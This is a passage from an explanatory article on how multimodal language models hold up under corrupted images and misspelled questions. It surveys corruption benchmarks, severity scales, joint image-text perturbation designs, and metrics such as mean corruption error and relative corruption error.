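# Robustness of multimodal language models to corrupted images and altered text

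## What does it mean for a multimodal model to be robust?

A multimodal language model, also called a vision-language model, VLM or MLLM, takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Most tests use sharp pictures and carefully written questions, but users often supply neither. Robustness is the degree to which a model's answers stay correct when its inputs get worse.

Suppose a traveller photographs a departure board while walking and types "wich platfrom does the 9:40 leave form?" The photograph has motion blur and the question has three typing errors. If the board shows platform 4 beside the 9:40, the right answer is still 4, and a robust model should give it as long as the digit is legible. If the blur has wiped out the digit, no model can recover it from the picture, and saying that the board is too blurred to read is more useful than a confident guess, even one that happens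 to be right.

Blurring an image is a corruption, a change to the image that isn't designed to cause errors. Misspelling words in the question is a text edit, a change to the question that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Doing both is a joint perturbation. An answer flips when the model is correct on the clean input but wrong on the altered one.

### From photograph to answer

Most open multimodal models chain three networks together: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. Parikh, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models*, write the chain out compactly. The encoder $E$ turns an image $X$ into a list of feature vectors, one for each small patch of the picture, $V = E(X)$. The projector $P$ maps those vectors into the format that the language model uses for text, $Z = P(V)$. The language model then takes the image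 tokens $Z$ together with the question's tokens $Q$ and produces the answer $A$ one token at a time:

$$p(A \mid Z, Q) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, Z, Q).$$

A token is the unit a language model works on, usually a word or part of one. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL puts the vectors for image patches, called image tokens, into the language model's context just like the embeddings of any other token.

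Before the encoder runs, software resizes the photograph and cuts it into patches. Qwen2.5-VL uses patches 14 pixels wide and groups the features of four neighbouring patches before they reach the language model, so each token covers a square of 28 by 28 pixels (*Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A small platform number could fit inside one such square. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), a photograph of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens in Qwen2.5-VL and 784 in the newer Qwen3-VL.

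Other models cut the image into tiles. *Qianfan-VL* (2025) describes tiles of 448 by 448 pixels plus a shrunken copy of the whole image, at 256 tokens each, so the same photograph would take four tiles and an overview, or 1,280 tokens. Zhao, Dang and colleagues found in *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) that larger inputs raised the token count substantially in QwenVL models but hardly at all in InternVL models. Two models can therefore turn the same blurred file into very different numbers of tokens, especially when the image is large.

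Blur damages an image's pixels before the model processes them. The tests in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) likewise alter the image before the model's standard preprocessing, so resizing acts on an already damaged picture. Blur removes fine detail, and *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) suggests that encoders with a fixed input resolution may lose such detail more readily than models like Qwen2.5-VL that adapt to the picture's size. This is a hypothesis, and the models compared also differ in size and numerical precision.

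Typing errors in the question bypass the image encoder and affect the language model directly by changing how the question splits into tokens. The language model is therefore the first component affected by both the typing errors and the image corruption.

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested at which layers a model's error on a corrupted image can still be repaired. They collected multiple-choice questions that seven open models answered correctly with a clean photograph and wrongly with a blurred, noisy or darkened one. They ran each model on the bad photograph, replaced the internal values of the image tokens at one layer of the language model with those from the clean run, and let the computation finish. This restored the right answer in 92–100% of cases at the earliest layer they tried, but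 only 0–2% at the last. By the last layer, the information that decides the answer has moved from the image positions to the text that follows them, and swapping in clean values there restored 99–100% of answers. The swap at the image positions lost most of its effect around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4.

Much of the harm is also concentrated in a few image tokens. In LLaVA-1.5's encoder, restoring about 15 well-chosen tokens out of 576 recovered half as many answers as restoring all of them. When tokens were restored in random order, it took about 127 to achieve the same result. This is consistent with the departure board example, where one or two tokens hold the digit. The experiment used artificial damage and models of 7 to 24 billion parameters, so the layer numbers are a poor guide to the largest systems.

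Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured how much corruption reduces accuracy at each stage of older models. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise objects from the outputs of the encoder and the projector, and compared the probes' accuracy with that of the model's written answers. For LLaVA-1.5, corruption lowered accuracy by 6.0 percentage points at the encoder, 6.5 at the projector and 2.8 in the written answers. They single out the projector as a weak point, but a half-point difference from the encoder on one dataset is little evidence for that.

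Their result for another model, BLIP-2, shows why a small drop in accuracy is a good sign only if the model was mostly right to begin with. Its written answers were 38.0% correct on clean images and 38.2% correct on corrupted ones, while the accuracy of the probe on its encoder fell from 98.0% to 95.2%. BLIP-2 makes so little use of the information from its encoder that corrupting the images has little effect on its answers.

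Some recent models don't follow the three-part chain. Gemma 4 12B, which Bhutani and colleagues tested, has no vision encoder. Instead, a single linear projection sends 280 image tokens straight into the language model. Qwen3-VL keeps the encoder but also adds features from three of the encoder's intermediate levels to the first three layers of the language model (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*), so image damage reaches the language model by several routes.

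### Corruption, attack and natural shift

Researchers use the word "robust" for three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

A common corruption comes from rain, a shaking hand or a compression setting, none of which depends on the model that will process the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to such changes as an average. For a classifier $f$ and a set of corruptions $C$, it is

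$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\left[P(f(c(x)) = y)\right],$$

the chance of a correct answer $y$ on a corrupted image $c(x)$, averaged over corruptions, ideally in proportion to how often each occurs in the world.

An adversarial perturbation is the product of a search. Someone looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most harm to a particular model, so the average becomes a minimum:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < b} P(f(x + \delta) = y),$$

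where $b$ limits the size of the change. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran such searches through a whole multimodal model. They allowed each colour value in the image to move by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. Accuracy on VQAv2, a set of short questions about photographs, fell from 75.7% to 34.7% for LLaVA with its usual encoder, CLIP.

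Attacks are specific to the model they target. With a limit of 4 steps, images that Malik and colleagues optimised against a LLaVA with a different encoder cut that model's score from 68.0% to 49.3%. The CLIP version, which is fragile when attacked directly, scored 75.8% on the same images, about what it scores on clean ones. Strong random transformations, which would count as damage on a clean photograph, also restored much of the accuracy that standard models lost on attacked images.

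Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained or tuned on and those it receives in use. Corruptions are one artificial way to create it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) reserves "natural" for test sets of unmodified images, such as a fresh collection of photographs, familiar objects in varied scenes, or neighbouring frames of a video. A departure board in another country, with a different typeface and photographed with a different phone camera, would be a natural shift.

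The study by Taori and colleagues also gives a strong reason not to infer one kind of robustness from another. It tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, including ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected to replicate the ImageNet benchmark's test set. The researchers asked whether classifiers that withstood artificial damage also did better on ImageNetV2 than their ordinary accuracy would predict. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Robustness to some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked performance on the new datasets more closely than average corruption robustness did, but training on those corruptions brought no substantial benefit on the new datasets.

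These classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, and most were trained only on ImageNet, so the figure of 0.24 may not hold for current multimodal models. The same caution still applies to them, because an average over simulated fog and noise does not measure how a model handles new typefaces.

Robustness to corruption and robustness to attack also need separate tests, because a gain in one only sometimes improves the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich, however, tested a defence that attackers had already broken and found that it still made a classifier's predictions markedly steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather.

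Natural shift is also harder to study because the altered picture usually has no clean version to compare it with. Bhutani and colleagues had 543 real photographs taken in poor light and could not run their repair experiment on any of them. Without a well-lit photograph of the same scene, nobody can tell whether the poor light caused a wrong answer or the model would have got it wrong anyway. Artificial corruption provides both versions, which explains much of its popularity.

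### ImageNet-C and graded severity

The standard design for corruption tests comes from image classification. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a classifier must pick the right label for each from 1,000 options. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 main types of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression.

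They used several severity levels, which "range from negligible to pulverizing", because a corruption's effect depends on its strength. A tester can plot accuracy against severity for one corruption, which gives a severity curve, or combine the results across levels into a single score. Where possible, they also varied the corruption within a level, for example by giving each image its own fog cloud.

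Under the benchmark's rules, networks should not be trained on the 15 test corruptions. The benchmark provides four extra types for tuning models. Earlier work had found that training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to handle other blurs, so a network trained on the test corruptions would seem more robust than it is.

Numbering distortions by severity implies that more visible distortions make inputs harder for a model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) calls this assumption severity monotonicity. A severity level is a setting in a program, and designers order the settings by how strong the distortion looks to a person, so a model's errors may not follow the same order. Level 3 in one benchmark also does not match level 3 in another. *VLM-RobustBench*, for example, borrows corruption types from ImageNet-C but uses three levels and sets their strengths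 afresh.

A classifier answers the same question about every picture, but a multimodal model gets a new one each time, and blur that hides a platform number may leave the people on the platform easy to count. The text can also contain errors. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, applied the graded design to image-text pairs, with 17 image corruptions and 16 text edits, including keyboard slips and scanning errors like "app1es". They altered either the image or the text, but not both, a design called a single-modality test here. The 12 models they tested are now far out of date, and a single-modality test cannot show what happens with the traveller's request, where both the image and the text are damaged.

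### Question formats

Multiple-choice questions are easy to score because a program only has to extract the chosen option from the reply. MMBench is a broad multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, and most of its questions depend heavily on the picture. MMMU-Pro has professional-level questions in 30 subjects, with ten options each in its standard version, and requires more reasoning.

In a multiple-choice test, the answer options affect how much image damage lowers accuracy. Random guessing earns 25% with four options and 10% with ten, so accuracy need not fall to zero when the image becomes useless. The options can also help a model answer correctly from a damaged image. If the choices are platforms 4, 11, 12 and 15, a model can pick 4 when all it can see is a smudge one digit wide.

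In short-answer tests such as VQAv2, the model has to produce an answer such as "4" itself, and the scorer compares it with reference answers. The model has no answer options to help it, but the scorer may mark a correct reply wrong if it comes in an unexpected form.

In localisation, also called grounding, the model has to give the position of an object, typically as the coordinates of a box around it. Some corruptions change the correct answer. Blur leaves the object in place, but a rotation or a warp moves it, so the reference box has to move too. Mirroring a photograph swaps left and right, which can change the correct answer in any question format. A tester who overlooks these changes will record correct answers as errors.

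## How are images and questions altered at graded strengths?

A graded test needs an operator, a small program that makes one kind of change, and a parameter that sets the strength of that change at each severity level. The parameter might be a radius in pixels for blur, or the chance of misspelling each word for typing errors.

### Image operators

Noise operators change pixels at random. Gaussian noise imitates a photograph taken in poor light by adding a random number to each pixel value, and its strength is the standard deviation of those numbers. Shot noise imitates the graininess caused by light arriving as separate particles. Its parameter falls from 60 at level 1, the mildest in ImageNet-C, to 3 at level 5, the harshest, because fewer particles make a grainier picture. Impulse noise turns 3% of pixels black or white at level 1 and 27% at level 5. *Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but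 More Fragile* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists these values and the parameters they belong to.

Blur operators mix neighbouring pixels. Gaussian blur is controlled by its radius. Defocus blur spreads each point over a disc, with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels in ImageNet-C. Motion blur smears the image along a line. Zoom blur combines a series of enlarged copies, leaving streaks that run out from the centre. At the top level, the copies are up to 1.33 times the original size. Glass blur scrambles nearby pixels, like frosted glass.

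Weather operators lay fog, frost, snow, rain or spatter over the image. Saxena and colleagues control the strength of fog and frost by opacity, from 0.2 to 1.0, and the strength of snow and rain by density. JPEG compression saves the image at a lower quality setting, which discards detail and leaves visible artefacts.

Geometric operators move parts of the image. Saxena and colleagues rotate pictures by 5, 15 or 30 degrees, and also shear them, tilt their perspective and warp them elastically, which stretches some small regions and squeezes others. Resampling changes the number of pixels. They downsample pictures at scales of 0.75, 0.35 and 0.15, and upsample them at scales of 1.5, 3 and 6, using interpolation to fill in the new pixels. Pixelation enlarges a low-resolution version of the picture until its pixels are visible as squares.

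Occlusion hides part of the image, for example 5%, 15% or 25% of its area, at a random position. Colour operators shift brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, or cut the number of available shades. A few changes, such as mirroring a picture or inverting its colours, are either on or off. Saxena and colleagues use 42 graded operators at three levels each and seven on-off ones, for a total of 133 settings.

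A single level can set several parameters. Elastic warping in ImageNet-C has one for how far pixels move, one for how smoothly the movement varies across the picture, and one for an overall distortion. For an image 224 pixels wide, the list by Xu and colleagues gives a movement parameter of 448 at levels 1 and 2 but 11 at level 3. The smoothing parameter falls from 157 to 18 to 2 over the same levels. Less smoothing makes the warping more local, so the two parameters have to be interpreted together, and the movement parameter alone does not show the order of the levels.

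Saving a corrupted image can damage it further. Hendrycks and Dietterich stored ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEGs, so their noisy images also have slight compression artifacts.

### Levels do not match across benchmarks

ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise has standard deviations of 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38 at levels 1 to 5, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) uses 5, 10, 20 and 30 on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files, which convert to 0.020, 0.039, 0.078 and 0.118 on ImageNet-C's scale. The strongest noise in *M3-Test* is therefore about as strong as ImageNet-C's level 2, and less than a third as strong as level 5.

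The mismatch also varies from one operator to the next:

| Operator and parameter | ImageNet-C, levels 1 to 5 | Saxena and colleagues, low to high | Wan and Wang, levels 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation (0 to 1 scale) | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.02, 0.06, 0.10 | 0.020, 0.039, 0.078, 0.118 |
| JPEG quality (lower is worse) | 25, 18, 15, 10, 7 | 80, 50, 20 | 70, 40, 20, 10 |
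| Reduced contrast, multiplier (lower is flatter) | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 |
| Pixelation, scale (lower is coarser) | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.25 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 | not used |
| Gaussian blur, radius in pixels | not among the 15 main types | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1, 2, 4, 6 |

By these numbers, Wan and Wang's level 4 corresponds roughly to ImageNet-C's level 2 for noise, level 4 for JPEG compression and level 1 for reduced contrast. Saxena and colleagues' "high" setting is milder than ImageNet-C's level 2 for noise and compression, equal to its level 4 for contrast and harsher than its level 5 for pixelation. No single conversion links the scales, so a result like "the model loses 5 points at level 3" means little without the operator and its parameter value.

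The same parameter value can degrade images by different amounts, because many parameters are measured in pixels. A blur radius of 6 pixels can make a platform number unreadable in an image 400 pixels wide but leave it legible in a photograph of the same scene 4,000 pixels wide, where the number is ten times as many pixels tall.

Levels don't match across operators within a single benchmark either. Qiu and colleagues, who reused ImageNet-C's parameters, used SSIM, a structural similarity score that equals 1 for identical pictures, to measure how much each operator changed the image. They concluded that the operators did comparable damage at each level, but their figures make that doubtful, since glass blur at level 3 scored 0.58, the same as impulse noise at level 1. SSIM is also computed without the question, so it can't show whether a digit needed for the answer is still readable.

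### Text operators

Wan and Wang edit questions in five ways, each at four levels. They illustrate the strongest level with the question "How long has ultimate frisbee been an official sport?"

| Text edit | What the program does | Strength, levels 1 to 4 | Result at level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Swaps, doubles, drops or changes the case of an inner letter | Chance per word: 8%, 18%, 32%, 48% | How lnog has ultimate frrisbee been an officail spOrt? |
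| Keyboard neighbour | Replaces an inner letter with one beside it on the keyboard | Same as for typos | How long has ultimate fridbee bewn an ovficial sport? |
| OCR-like confusion | Replaces letters with lookalikes, as scanning software does | Chance per word: 12%, 22%, 34%, 48%; then per letter: 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% | How long has ultimat3 frisbee b33n an offlclal sport? |
| Spacing and punctuation | Doubles spaces, drops punctuation, adds commas | Chance of doubling a space: 6%, 14%, 24%, 34% | Six of eight spaces doubled, question mark gone |
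| Casing | Switches letters between upper and lower case | Chance per letter: 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% | How long Has ultiMate frisbee been an Official sport? |

The two chances for OCR-like edits multiply, so a letter that the program can confuse has a 3.6% chance of changing at level 1 and a 29% chance at level 4.

Other benchmarks edit whole words. Qiu and colleagues replace words with synonyms, insert words, swap two words or delete some, and they set the strength by the number of edits or the probability of an edit. In their example, they change the caption "An orange metal bowl strainer filled with apples" by replacing "metal" with "alloy" or inserting "old" before "orange". They also rephrase whole sentences in a formal, casual, active or passive style, or translate them into German and back.

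There is no obvious way to grade the strength of rephrasing, and Qiu and colleagues give it only one level. When text is rephrased by translating it into another language and back, Tran (2026), in *perturber*, suggests varying the strength through the choice of intermediate language, since a more distant language tends to produce a looser paraphrase.

Strength doesn't have to come in steps. *Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a tester for object localisation with a severity $S$ anywhere from 0 to 1, which it converts into an editing probability:

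$$P = 0.1 + 0.8S.$$

The halfway point, $S = 0.5$, gives a probability of 50%. Wan and Wang's scale for typos ends at 48%.

Tran's *perturber* is an open-source library of 68 text edits, including some that a reader can't see, such as replacing a Latin letter with an identical-looking Cyrillic one. Tran built it because researchers usually write their own versions of common edits, so "typos" in two studies may be different edits. In the table above, for example, Wan and Wang count "spOrt" as a typo, although many people would call it a casing error, which Wan and Wang treat as a separate family.

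### Keeping the answer the same

If an edit turns "the 9:40" into "the 9:50", a model that answers the new question correctly will appear to have failed. Wan and Wang try to prevent this with rules built into the operators. Their programs never misspell question words, words for quantity or direction, negations, anything containing a digit, or words shorter than four characters. Typos and keyboard slips never change a word's first or last letter, and they affect at most one place in the word. OCR-like edits keep the first character. Edits below level 4 always keep the question mark.

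In the traveller's question, "Which platform does the 9:40 leave from?", these rules would protect "which", "the" and "9:40". They would also rule out "wich", one of the traveller's actual mistakes, so they make the test safer but somewhat less realistic. The ban on altering short words doesn't seem to cover casing, since the frisbee example contains "Has", but that capital letter doesn't change the meaning.

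Rules like these can still allow a bad edit. For example, A and S are neighbours on a keyboard, so one slip can turn "coat" into "cost". Wan and Wang therefore had two annotators check 300 edited questions, five for each combination of text family, level and source dataset. Both judged that all 300 were readable, kept their meaning and still required the same kind of answer. With a sample of that size, the 95% lower bound on the share of valid edits is 98.7%, so up to about 1.3% of the benchmark's 30,000 edits, or some 390, could still be faulty.

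Qiu and colleagues instead filtered the edited sentences with a language model, which scored how similar each was to the original. If the score was too low, the program tried again, up to 100 times, before discarding the sentence. Ten volunteers then looked at 5,000 image-text pairs each, with either the image or the text altered, and judged that 99% still belonged together. Requiring an image and text to match is weaker than requiring the answer to a question to stay the same. A caption that now mentions an "old" strainer can still fit the photograph, but adding a word to a question can change its meaning.

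*VLTest* (2026) describes a stricter text filter that requires the original and edited versions to imply each other. It also sets a minimum similarity for images and adds rules about how the image and text must relate, because the right answer depends on both.

Tran measured whether edits preserved meaning by having a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, compare 313 pairs of texts. The model rated the meaning unchanged in every pair with altered layout but in only 74% of those with word-level edits such as typos and synonyms. The average over all edits meant to preserve meaning was 67%. These figures are unreliable for any particular edit because they come from six source texts and some scores were low because the model handled computer-readable formats poorly. They are still a good reason to check edits labelled harmless in a benchmark.

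Images are harder to protect because there is no list of pixels that must stay unchanged. Wan and Wang use only blur, noise, JPEG compression, brightness and contrast, none of which moves an object or swaps left and right. They also leave out datasets that test reading text in images, so their test would not include the departure board. Their human check covered only the questions, and a blur radius of 6 pixels could erase a small object that a question asks about.

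### From one altered input to two

The 2022 benchmark by Qiu and colleagues had 85 image settings and 60 text settings, but each test altered either the image or the text, not both. Its tasks included matching captions to images, judging whether a sentence was true of an image, and writing captions.

*Benchmarking Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to more than 100 models, with 29 image corruptions and 23 text corruptions in light and heavy versions. Its benchmark, MMCBench, also altered one input at a time. Models that take images had to describe corrupted pictures, while models that generate images or speech received corrupted text.

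MMCBench scores self-consistency, mainly by how closely a model's description of a corrupted picture matches the original picture. It has no reference answers, so it can't measure how accurately a model answers questions. The score also penalizes a model that cautiously declines to describe a corrupted picture. Zhang and colleagues attribute MiniGPT-v2's last place among the models that describe images to its tendency not to caption corrupted pictures.

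Wan and Wang alter both inputs and cover every pairing of their settings. For an image $I$ and a question $Q$, a joint input is

$$x^{a,b}(i,j) = \left(T^{I}_{a,i}(I),\; T^{Q}_{b,j}(Q)\right),$$

where $a$ is the image family, such as blur, and $i$ its level, while $b$ is the text family, such as typos, and $j$ its level. The image level and the text level vary separately, so heavy blur can meet a light typo. Five image families and five text families make 25 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 combinations of strength, which gives 400 joint conditions per question.

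Level 0 leaves the image or text unchanged. Including it adds one clean input, 20 with only the image altered and 20 with only the text altered, which brings the total to 441 per question. With 1,500 questions and four models, Wan and Wang collected 2,646,000 answers.

The joint inputs reuse the image files and edited questions from the single-modality tests. If a model fails on a blurred board paired with a misspelled question, the tester can look up the model's answers to the same blurred board with the clean question and to the clean board with the same misspelled question. If both were correct, the failure appeared only with the combination. If the joint input used new typos instead, those typos alone might have caused the failure. *VLTest* uses the same comparison and calls the clean, image-only, text-only and joint inputs the four cells of a joint test.

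These comparisons also give some protection against faulty edits. If an edit changed the question's meaning, the text-only input would usually fail too, so the tester would not attribute the joint failure to the combination.

The grid is large, but it applies only one image corruption and one text edit at a time, so it does not include a photograph that is both blurred and heavily compressed. Combining all five image operators, each at five settings including "off", would give every picture 3,125 versions. Combining the text edits in the same way would bring the total to almost 10 million combinations per question.

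Testers can save money by running only part of the grid, such as the 25 pairings of the strongest image setting with the strongest text setting. However, Wan and Wang found that this misses many of the questions that models fail in the rest of the grid.

### Seeds, separate draws and unchanged questions

Most operators involve chance, such as where noise falls or which word gets a typo. A seed is the number that starts a program's random generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. Saxena and colleagues calculate one for each question from its position $i$ in the dataset:

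$$s_i = (1234 \times 1{,}000{,}003 + i) \bmod 2^{32}.$$

Every model therefore receives the same corrupted version of each picture, and the noise varies from picture to picture. The formula doesn't include the severity level, so the strong noise on a picture can be the weak noise scaled up.

Wan and Wang include the level in the seed, so each level's edits are drawn separately and a higher level need not contain the edits of a lower one. Level 2 might misspell "official", while level 4 might misspell "ultimate" and "sport" but leave "official" alone. A picture can even be darker at level 3 and lighter at level 4. A model can therefore fail a question at level 2 and pass it at level 4 because the milder edit changed a more important word. Over many questions, the amount of change still rises with the level on average.

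Both benchmarks use only one draw for each question, operator and level. Saxena and colleagues argue that because their corruptions are deterministic, irregular results "reflect true model behavior rather than sampling variance". This is true of the particular images they tested, but a fixed seed only makes a result repeatable. Further draws would be needed to show whether the same irregularity appears with new noise of equal strength.

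Chance can also leave a question untouched. If a question has $n$ words that the program may edit, and it edits each one independently with probability $p$, the chance that nothing changes is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

The frisbee question has six editable words. A typo operator would leave it unchanged about 61% of the time at level 1, where $p$ is 0.08, and about 2% of the time at level 4. For a question with only two editable words, the figures are 85% and 27%.

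Wan and Wang prepared 661,500 inputs for each model, but only 384,069 were distinct. Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 questions correctly in the clean test and in every single-modality test, and these questions had 216,000 joint inputs. After Wan and Wang kept only the joint inputs in which both the image and the text had changed, and removed a small number of inconsistently scored duplicates, 119,610 (55%) remained.

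Text edits can look milder than they are because they leave some questions unchanged. If 60% of questions stay the same and accuracy falls by 5 points on the rest, overall accuracy falls by only 2 points. Noise alters practically every picture, so image corruptions are not understated in this way. A fair comparison requires either the share of questions that changed or a separate score for those questions.

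## How is a severity curve summarised, and what can the summary hide?

The benchmark by Saxena and colleagues produces 42 severity curves for every model on each dataset. That is too many to compare by eye, so researchers reduce them to a few numbers, each of which leaves out some information.

For example, three hypothetical models could each answer 80% of questions correctly on clean images and lose an average of 6 percentage points over five severity levels.

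| Model | Points lost at levels 1 to 5 | Mean loss | Worst loss | Slope, points per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 10 | 2.0 |
| B | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0, 30 | 6 | 30 | 4.3 |

The mean loss is the same for all three, but C is the best choice for a traveller whose photographs of departure boards are slightly blurred and the worst for someone whose camera sometimes fails badly.

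### Drop, retention and slope

Let $A_0$ be a model's clean accuracy and $A_{c,s}$ its accuracy under corruption $c$ at level $s$. The drop is the difference in percentage points, and retention is the share of clean accuracy that survives:

$$\Delta_{c,s} = A_0 - A_{c,s}, \qquad R_{c,s} = \frac{A_{c,s}}{A_0}.$$

The performance drop rate is the drop as a share of clean accuracy:

$$\text{PDR}_{c,s} = \frac{\Delta_{c,s}}{A_0} = 1 - R_{c,s}.$$

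A fall from 80% to 72% is a drop of 8 points, a retention of 90% and a performance drop rate of 10%. A fall from 40% to 32% is also a drop of 8 points, but the performance drop rate is 20%.

In *Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, Ishmam, Tashdeed and colleagues (2024) also use the slope of the curve. They tested six models on 16,000 questions about 3,000 photographs from VQAv2, with 14 corruptions at five levels. For each model and corruption, they fitted a straight line to the error at levels 0 to 5 and recorded its slope.

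A slope treats the levels as evenly spaced, although a benchmark's designers choose the spacing. It also understates damage that appears at the lowest levels. PNP, an older system that chains separate captioning and question-answering models, performed worst. Its error rose by about 23 points at level 1 and then barely changed, so the rise averaged 24 points over the five levels. The average rise for a model called VLE was only 9 points. Yet the slopes were close, at 4.0 points per level for PNP and 3.4 for VLE.

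Their overall score is a weighted average of five measures: the slope, the relative jump in error at level 1, the range of the error, the average error and the average rise above clean error. They first rescale each measure so that the lowest value in the experiment is 0 and the highest is 1. Adding one very poor model to the experiment can therefore change every other model's score.

The choice of weights can also change the ranking. With equal weights, ViLT ranked as the most robust model, although its average accuracy was only 66%, against 73% for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. When average error received 60% of the weight, LLaVA-1.5 ranked first.

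Even a plain average needs a definition, because it depends on which severity levels are included. Ishmam and colleagues include the clean images as a sixth level in their averages, which makes the damage look smaller. They calculate a relative drop of 31% for PNP, but the drop is about 37% over the five corrupted levels alone.

### Errors relative to a reference model

Mean corruption error, or mCE, comes from ImageNet-C. It compares a model's errors with those of a fixed reference model, so that a corruption that is hard for everyone doesn't dominate the average. For one corruption type,

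$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_s (1 - A_{c,s})}{\sum_s (1 - A^{\text{ref}}_{c,s})},$$

and mCE is the average of $\text{CE}_c$ over all types, written as a percentage. A score of 100 matches the reference model, and lower is better. Saxena and colleagues took the model with the lowest clean accuracy on each dataset as the reference: Gemma-3-12B on MMBench and Molmo2-8B on MMMU-Pro.

A low mCE can come from high clean accuracy alone. On clean MMBench images, Qwen3-VL-30B makes 63% as many errors as Gemma, and InternVL3.5-14B makes 91% as many. Their mCEs are 62.9 and 92.0, so for these two models mCE adds almost nothing to the clean scores. It adds more for InternVL3.5-4B, whose mCE of 98.3 is noticeably worse than its clean error ratio of 93%.

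Hendrycks and Dietterich anticipated this and also defined a relative mCE, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. It measures the error that corruption adds, so a model with high error on clean images can still score well.

### How much was the image worth?

None of these measures shows whether a model needed the picture in the first place. To find out, a tester removes the image and asks the same questions. If $A_\varnothing$ is the accuracy without an image, the visual gain is

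$$\text{VG} = A_0 - A_\varnothing.$$

Relative corruption error, or RCE, divides the drop by this gain:

$$\text{RCE}_{c,s} = \frac{\Delta_{c,s}}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%.$$

At 100%, the model does no better with the corrupted picture than with no picture at all, and above 100% it does worse.

Qwen3-VL-4B's worst drop on MMMU-Pro is 7.4 points. The table shows how that drop, and a hypothetical drop of the same size on MMBench, would appear under each measure.

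| Measure for Qwen3-VL-4B | MMMU-Pro | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 31.5% | 88.4% |
| No-image baseline | 24.4% | 40.2% |
| Visual gain | 7.1 points | 48.2 points |
| Accuracy after a 7.4-point drop | 24.1% | 81.0% |
| Retention | 77% | 92% |
| Performance drop rate | 23% | 8% |
| RCE | 104% | 15% |

On MMMU-Pro, the drop wipes out everything the model gained from the images. On MMBench, it would leave most of the gain intact.

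A model that hardly uses the image can also look robust. Qwen3-VL-4B's RCE on MMMU-Pro, averaged over all 133 settings, is −6.8%, the best of the nine models in the main comparison. Since its visual gain is 7.1 points, this means it scored on average about 0.5 points higher on corrupted images than on clean ones. It beat its clean score in 99 of the 133 settings.

However, its mCE is 98.9, so it makes nearly as many errors as the reference model, whose clean accuracy is only 31.2%. Qwen3-VL-30B has a much worse mean RCE of 12.1%, but it still answers about 39% of questions correctly on corrupted images, compared with 32% for the smaller model. The larger model can lose more accuracy because it gains more from the images.

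Saxena and colleagues take the negative RCE as confirmation that the 4B model makes little use of images on this test. The small visual gain is better evidence than the negative RCE, because all 133 drops are measured from the same clean score. If the model happened to score slightly low on the clean images, most corruptions would appear to help.

RCE is also unstable when the visual gain is small. One more point of drop raises this model's RCE by 14 percentage points on MMMU-Pro but only 2 on MMBench.

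### Worst cases, flips and levels out of order

An average over many harmless settings can conceal a few disastrous ones. The worst-case drop is the largest drop in the test:

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_{c,s} \Delta_{c,s}.$$

The severe-failure rate is the share of settings in which the drop exceeds a tenth of clean accuracy:

$$\text{SFR} = \frac{\text{number of settings with } \Delta_{c,s} > 0.1\,A_0}{\text{total number of settings}}.$$

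The severe-failure rate measures how many drops exceed a threshold, but not how far they exceed it. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the threshold is 3.2 points on MMMU-Pro and 8.8 on MMBench, so a 7.4-point drop is a severe failure only on MMMU-Pro. The model's rate is 3.8% on both benchmarks, or five of 133 settings, which doesn't reflect that its worst drop on MMBench is 26.3 points.

The drop itself can hide changes that cancel out. Some questions flip from right to wrong, while others go from wrong to right, which can be called recoveries. If $F$ is the share of all questions that flip and $G$ the share that recover, then

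$$\Delta = F - G.$$

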